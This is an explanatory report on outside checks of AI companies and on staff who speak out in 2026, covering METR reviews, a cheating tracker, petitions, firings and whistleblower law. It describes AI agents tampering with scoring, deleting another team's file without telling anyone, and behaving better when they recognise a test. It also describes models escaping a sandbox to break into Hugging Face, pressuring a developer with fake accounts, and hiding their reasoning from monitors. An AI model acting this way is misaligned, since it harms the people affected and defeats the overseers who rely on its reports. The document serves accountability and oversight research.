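In November METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access to internal data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and the company has since extended that monitoring.

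METR can do this only because companies give it access. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR also shares a research centre with employees of AI companies and admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at such companies. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably not be allowed to do the audit.

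A month after that criticism, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, though it can remove confidential information. For the November review, METR could say whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. These terms address part of Gyges's objection, because METR can now embarrass the company with much better information, but METR still can't stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The reviews are valuable mostly because METR has been willing to write that a client's evidence was inadequate, which Boeing's employees often felt unable to do when checking aircraft for the FAA.

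### Gray Swan's tracker

Most public safety figures for AI models come from the companies that make them, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers seventeen kinds of test, including one of how easily users can trick a model into helping with chemical weapons.

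The test that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Each model works through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

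| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means very little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to dismiss. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that a deleted file matters because the same model may cheat when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face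 in July were looking for the answers to a test.

The tracker is too new to have changed anything. Google's newer Neon cheats much less than its older Flash, but Google released both before the tracker appeared. The two models may also differ in size and purpose. Still, this rating has a better chance of affecting companies than most. A business that pays for an agent loses money when the agent fakes its work, and can switch to another company's model fairly easily. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

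Gray Swan could test the effect of publicity directly by measuring twenty faults, publishing the results for ten chosen at random, and checking after a year whether those ten had improved faster. It would have to withhold the other results from customers for a while, so the test would suit the less dangerous faults.

### Improving only what is measured

A company can raise its product's score on a test without making the product safer. Buolamwini and Gebru used a small collection of photographs of politicians, and a program could have learned to handle similar portraits without improving much on other pictures. This is less of a concern because the companies did not have the photographs before the second test. IBM set out to widen the range of faces in its training data, but for one collection it used pictures from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them, which created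 a new problem that the critics had not measured.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train models on them. This guards against memorised answers, but not against the safetywashing that Ren's group described. A model can also detect that it is being tested even if it hasn't seen the questions before.

In November 2026 a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate dropped to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) also reports almost no cheating by the new model in most of the other tests. On a task from a different benchmark, however, it exploited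 a weakness in the scoring, and in some runs it said its solution used different numbers from those in its code.

The work took a few days and covered a small number of tasks, and peralice calls the results tentative. They don't show that Gray Swan's 4.1% for the same model is wrong, since Gray Swan used different tasks. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, any published score may make the model look safer than it is, and training against such tests could make the problem worse. An AI company could unintentionally produce something like Volkswagen's emissions software, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

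During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI both have good access to the models, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models realising they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do, so ability scores may be unreliable too.

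Records of ordinary use would help settle this, because the work a model does for customers usually looks less like a test. Companies already monitor some of that work. If they let an outside group such as METR check a random sample and publish how often it found cheating, a company could improve its figure only by changing how its models behave in ordinary use or by hiding the cheating better.

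## AI company staff who speak in public, from 2023

Outside evaluators such as METR see only what an AI company agrees to show them. The company's own staff see much more, but may not be able to act on it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, asking software engineers in many kinds of organisation what ethical concerns they had had about their work and what they had done about them. Some had worried about simple bugs, others about military uses, surveillance or advertising, and a few doubted that their industry should exist at all.

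The study covered concerns that people already had, so it can't show how many engineers have none. It is more useful for understanding what stops engineers from acting on their concerns. Some needed the job for their salary or visa. Others worked for firms that made money from what they objected to. Widder's group concluded that even well-paid engineers often lacked the power to fix what worried them, and that they needed collective power as well as help in spotting ethical problems. This fits Johnson's finding that bad publicity made workplaces safer where unions were strong.

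In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that researchers at AI companies had told her off the record that they expected serious harm, especially to jobs, but kept building anyway. She said "doomer" had become an insult in Silicon Valley for anyone who wanted to slow down, and she thought this kept some young people out of safety work. Sun also pointed out that unions bargained over automation for factory workers in the last century, but most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them.

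### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test models, so the promise was in effect a budget, which is one of the easier signs of safety work to check.

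OpenAI's promise of computing power for the team was hard to check. The company did not explain whether the team would have a fifth of the machines at any one time, or a fifth of one year's use spread over four years, which would be 5% a year. The promise also covered only the computing capacity the company had secured by July 2023. If its capacity later grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the total.

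Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. By then OpenAI had broken up the team and moved its members to other groups.

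Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure that would confirm or refute their account. But Leike made much the same complaint under his own name, and the company had good reason to publish a favorable figure if it had one. The team did do safety work, publishing experiments in December 2023, for example, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Still, OpenAI had won credit for promising a budget that it apparently never delivered, and the public learned of this only because people left the company.

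### Agreements not to criticise

Staff who left were not always free to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and policy, refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

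Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back. It removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises within about a week of the first report.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, covered for Time. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers that worried the signers broke no law. They therefore asked the companies to commit to four principles, which AI for Less Suffering, an online collection of claims about AI, summarises:

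- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns
- a culture in which staff may criticise the company to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI had already given up most of its non-disparagement terms by then, and in October 2024 it published its policy on how staff can raise concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. No large AI company seems to have accepted the fourth principle. It would have been the hardest for them to accept, because it lets the employee judge when the other routes have failed.

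All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

### The July incident and the petition

Two years later, hundreds of current employees signed a petition by name, a week after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two models, one of them already on sale, used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a closed test and onto the Internet, then used stolen login details to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed, and they stopped it and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it with its own work.

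OpenAI shut down the unreleased model. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the incident also forced the company to pause training new models. Because a pause costs money, it is better evidence that managers took the danger seriously than their statements to reporters.

The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was for the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, although some news reports said they had.

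On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count of how many people at each company had signed in about the first day. The count uses staff numbers from LinkedIn.

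| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The staff numbers include people in jobs such as sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher, and it was certainly higher among the best-known ones. Sutskever and Leike, who had led OpenAI's dissolved team, both signed while working at other companies.

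Some signers went well beyond the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### When executives sign their employees' petition

Unusually for a petition, this one was signed by powerful people, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed it almost at once, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

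The executives' support made signing much safer for everyone else, since a company can hardly punish people for agreeing with its chief executive. That probably explains much of the difference from 2024. The 2024 signers also made demands of their own employers, while those who signed the 2026 petition asked the companies for nothing. The long list of names is therefore good evidence of what many AI researchers believe, but weak evidence that they could oppose their managers.

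Executives control how fast their own companies move, but they say competition led them to ask Washington for help. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, and may not make the world any safer. If that is right, the companies need an international agreement that they can't create themselves.

The lack of a treaty does not excuse the companies from doing what they can alone. A company can still delay a particular model, give its safety staff more computing power or let outsiders see its records. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the petition, thinks all the companies invest far too little in alignment and would each benefit from investing more. Some people also suspect a commercial motive, because a rule that froze everyone's pace would suit the companies already in front. But it would also hold back Anthropic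 and OpenAI, whose investors are counting on fast growth.

Nate Soares, who had urged people to speak more bluntly about AI, gave the petition a mixed review. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. The engineers would look foolish, he added, if they began a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes. But he welcomed the petition's admission that society might need to buy time. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures, and from less important people, which is surely true. A week later Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the petition in a call for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

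One way to judge the executives is by whether their companies help build the tools they asked for. In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, based on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI released figures for its own models. That is a modest start, which the company made without any government effort behind it.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. KSL's *Gambling with our lives*, a CNN report, notes that such concerns were not new. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they were worried about safety.

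The post attracted much more attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he added. He put the chance at under 10% over the next decade and said the company had no plan for keeping control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He soon clarified that present models had little chance of seizing that kind of power, as the company's risk report explained. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

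Coxon's complaint was that the companies were moving too fast, and only slowing down would answer it. Coxon did not describe a particular fault that somebody could repair, whereas Bridenbaugh, when he left General Electric in 1976, could point to a tank that might not survive an accident. The owners eventually strengthened the tank.

Soon afterwards, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* presents the essay as a response to the uproar over Hubinger's post. The resignation can't fully explain these promises, because METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August and legislators were already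 alarmed. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a hoax.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within about three weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI fired three of the people who had been working with outside organisations on safety. Tech Times UK reported the firings on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI answered the next day.

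Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had been working on an agreement in which AI companies would commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehaviour, but newer models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

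Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a different account for each person.

- Korbak says he followed the company's policies as they then stood, at a time when OpenAI was still writing the rules for such investigations. He was told, as he wrote on X, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
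- Wang says she had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to end that access when she no longer needed it. It failed to do so, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information for a news article about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

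OpenAI's account is much shorter. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what information they had mishandled or who had received it.

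Nobody disputes that all three worked on safety or that OpenAI fired them, and at least Korbak's job included dealing with outsiders. It is not known whether they broke the rules, whether the rules were clear, or why the company fired them instead of warning them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. That explanation would fit his case and Korbak's better than Wang's, because her own account is about a misdirected email and has little to do with safety.

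OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets. An agreement on how companies will design future models would almost inevitably involve what each of them plans to build, and a careless message could help a competitor. But OpenAI is asking people to trust that its policies were as clear as it says, which only its own records could confirm. OpenAI has given a reason, unlike BART's managers in 1972, who gave none in writing. But the reason has no details, so its remaining staff know little more about what they may say.

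That matters even if the company was right about all three. Safety staff who don't know what is allowed will probably avoid many things that are. If Wang's account is accurate, she promptly reported her own slip, as people are supposed to do under any near-miss reporting system, and colleagues who heard what happened to her may keep quiet about theirs. To show that this fear is exaggerated, OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns its employees raised before and after October.

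The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations.

### What outside evaluators got

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a six-week plan to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains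 models by trial and reward.

The assessors will see unreleased models and non-public training records. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how any cuts affect its conclusions.

The terms still fall well short of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, that Apollo can't publish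 something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These conditions would have seriously hindered Ford and Kendall in 1971. They learned that Oak Ridge's scientists shared their doubts about reactor cooling by visiting and talking to them without the AEC listening in. An OpenAI employee with similar doubts would now have to tell an assessor about them with the company's knowledge, a few weeks after it fired three people over sensitive information.

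OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had created the programme without being forced to, but agreed that it did not meet the promise. He thought Goodfire's part, mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, looked a lot like contract work.

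Anthropic had made the same promise and kept more of it, giving METR's staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic's example is probably the best evidence that OpenAI could have offered more.

### The November report

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

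Her sources gave two technical reasons. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating, which can include bypassing safety controls. The second was the loss of readable reasoning, which Balesni had been trying to prevent. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

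Several employees told her they feared the companies would choose profit over safety, and that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In July many of those executives had signed the same petition as their staff.

All this comes from two dozen unnamed people, too few to show what most employees at such large companies believe. Worried people are also more likely to call a reporter. But the technical complaints match what the companies and their outside testers have published, including Pachocki's statement that models' reasoning is becoming harder to read. Given these problems, the people who see the models every day are probably worried.

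A spokesperson for OpenAI told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good reply to the idea of simply not releasing dangerous models, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had never been released. Customers, regulators and journalists therefore can't judge the danger from the products on sale, and the public depends on what employees are willing and allowed to say about the models that matter most.

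### What the law protects

Coxon posted on X, Korbak exchanged messages with METR, and Mills's sources talked to a reporter. American whistleblower law probably would not have protected any of these disclosures, because it mostly covers reports to the government or to an employee's own managers.

| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Mainly staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act |
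| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
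| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees and contractors, current or former | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |

SB 53 is the first American law written to protect AI company staff who report dangers. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a developer of the most advanced models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a danger or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real. That standard is sensible for engineers who, like Boisjoly, cannot quantify their concern.

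*California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) sets a high threshold for the danger itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The Therac-25 injured six people, so an engineer's warning about that machine's actual record would not have met the threshold.

Most employees also don't qualify as "covered" under SB 53. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a breach of it, but protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group. An engineer who builds training software may not, even though people outside the safety team often notice a fault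 first. Legislators also took contractors out of the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes other late changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The law does meet one demand of the 2024 letter by requiring the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, which is critical of the law overall, the company must update the employee every month on its response to the report. It must also share the reports with its directors at least four times a year, leaving out any director or officer whom a report accuses. Challenger's launch officials never heard the engineers' objections, and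 a rule like this at least makes it harder for middle managers to withhold a warning.

SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers at OpenAI. They almost certainly counted as covered employees, since their job was to assess the risks the law covers. But METR is neither a government body nor part of the company, so an employee who tells METR about a danger has not made a protected report. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for the way he talked to METR, he would probably have to rely on other legal protections.

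New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general labour law. That law is broader than California's in some respects. It covers contractors and all employees, not just safety staff, and it doesn't require 50 possible victims. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. The RAISE Act should help indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An employee who reveals that a company hid an incident will therefore be reporting a breach of law.

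The European rules come closest to what the signers of the 2024 letter wanted. Under the directive, a person who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities don't act within three months, or six in some cases. People can also go public immediately if the danger to the public is imminent. If an employer punishes someone after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason, which would have helped anyone in Korbak's position. But the directive only covers breaches of EU law, so someone who reports a danger that the AI Act doesn't address gets no protection. The directive is also unlikely to give much help to engineers in San Francisco, where much of the work happens.

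In May 2025, six senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would apply nationwide. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees could complain to the Department of Labor, or sue in federal court if the department did not act. They could win their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could sign these rights away. The ban on such contracts would address agreements like those OpenAI used to have departing employees sign. The bill's main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, says these agreements discourage people from coming forward, and 22 groups have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee as of June 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

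Passing the bill might help less than its supporters hope. As under the bill, employees who report fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act complain to the Labor Department first, and in that law's early years they hardly ever won at that stage. The bill would also do little for staff who talk to outside evaluators because, like SB 53, it protects only reports to the government or inside the company. Legislators could close that gap by adding approved evaluators to the people to whom staff may report. OpenAI and Anthropic already let such evaluators into their buildings and show them confidential material, so the companies would find it hard to argue that employees can't be trusted to talk to the evaluators.
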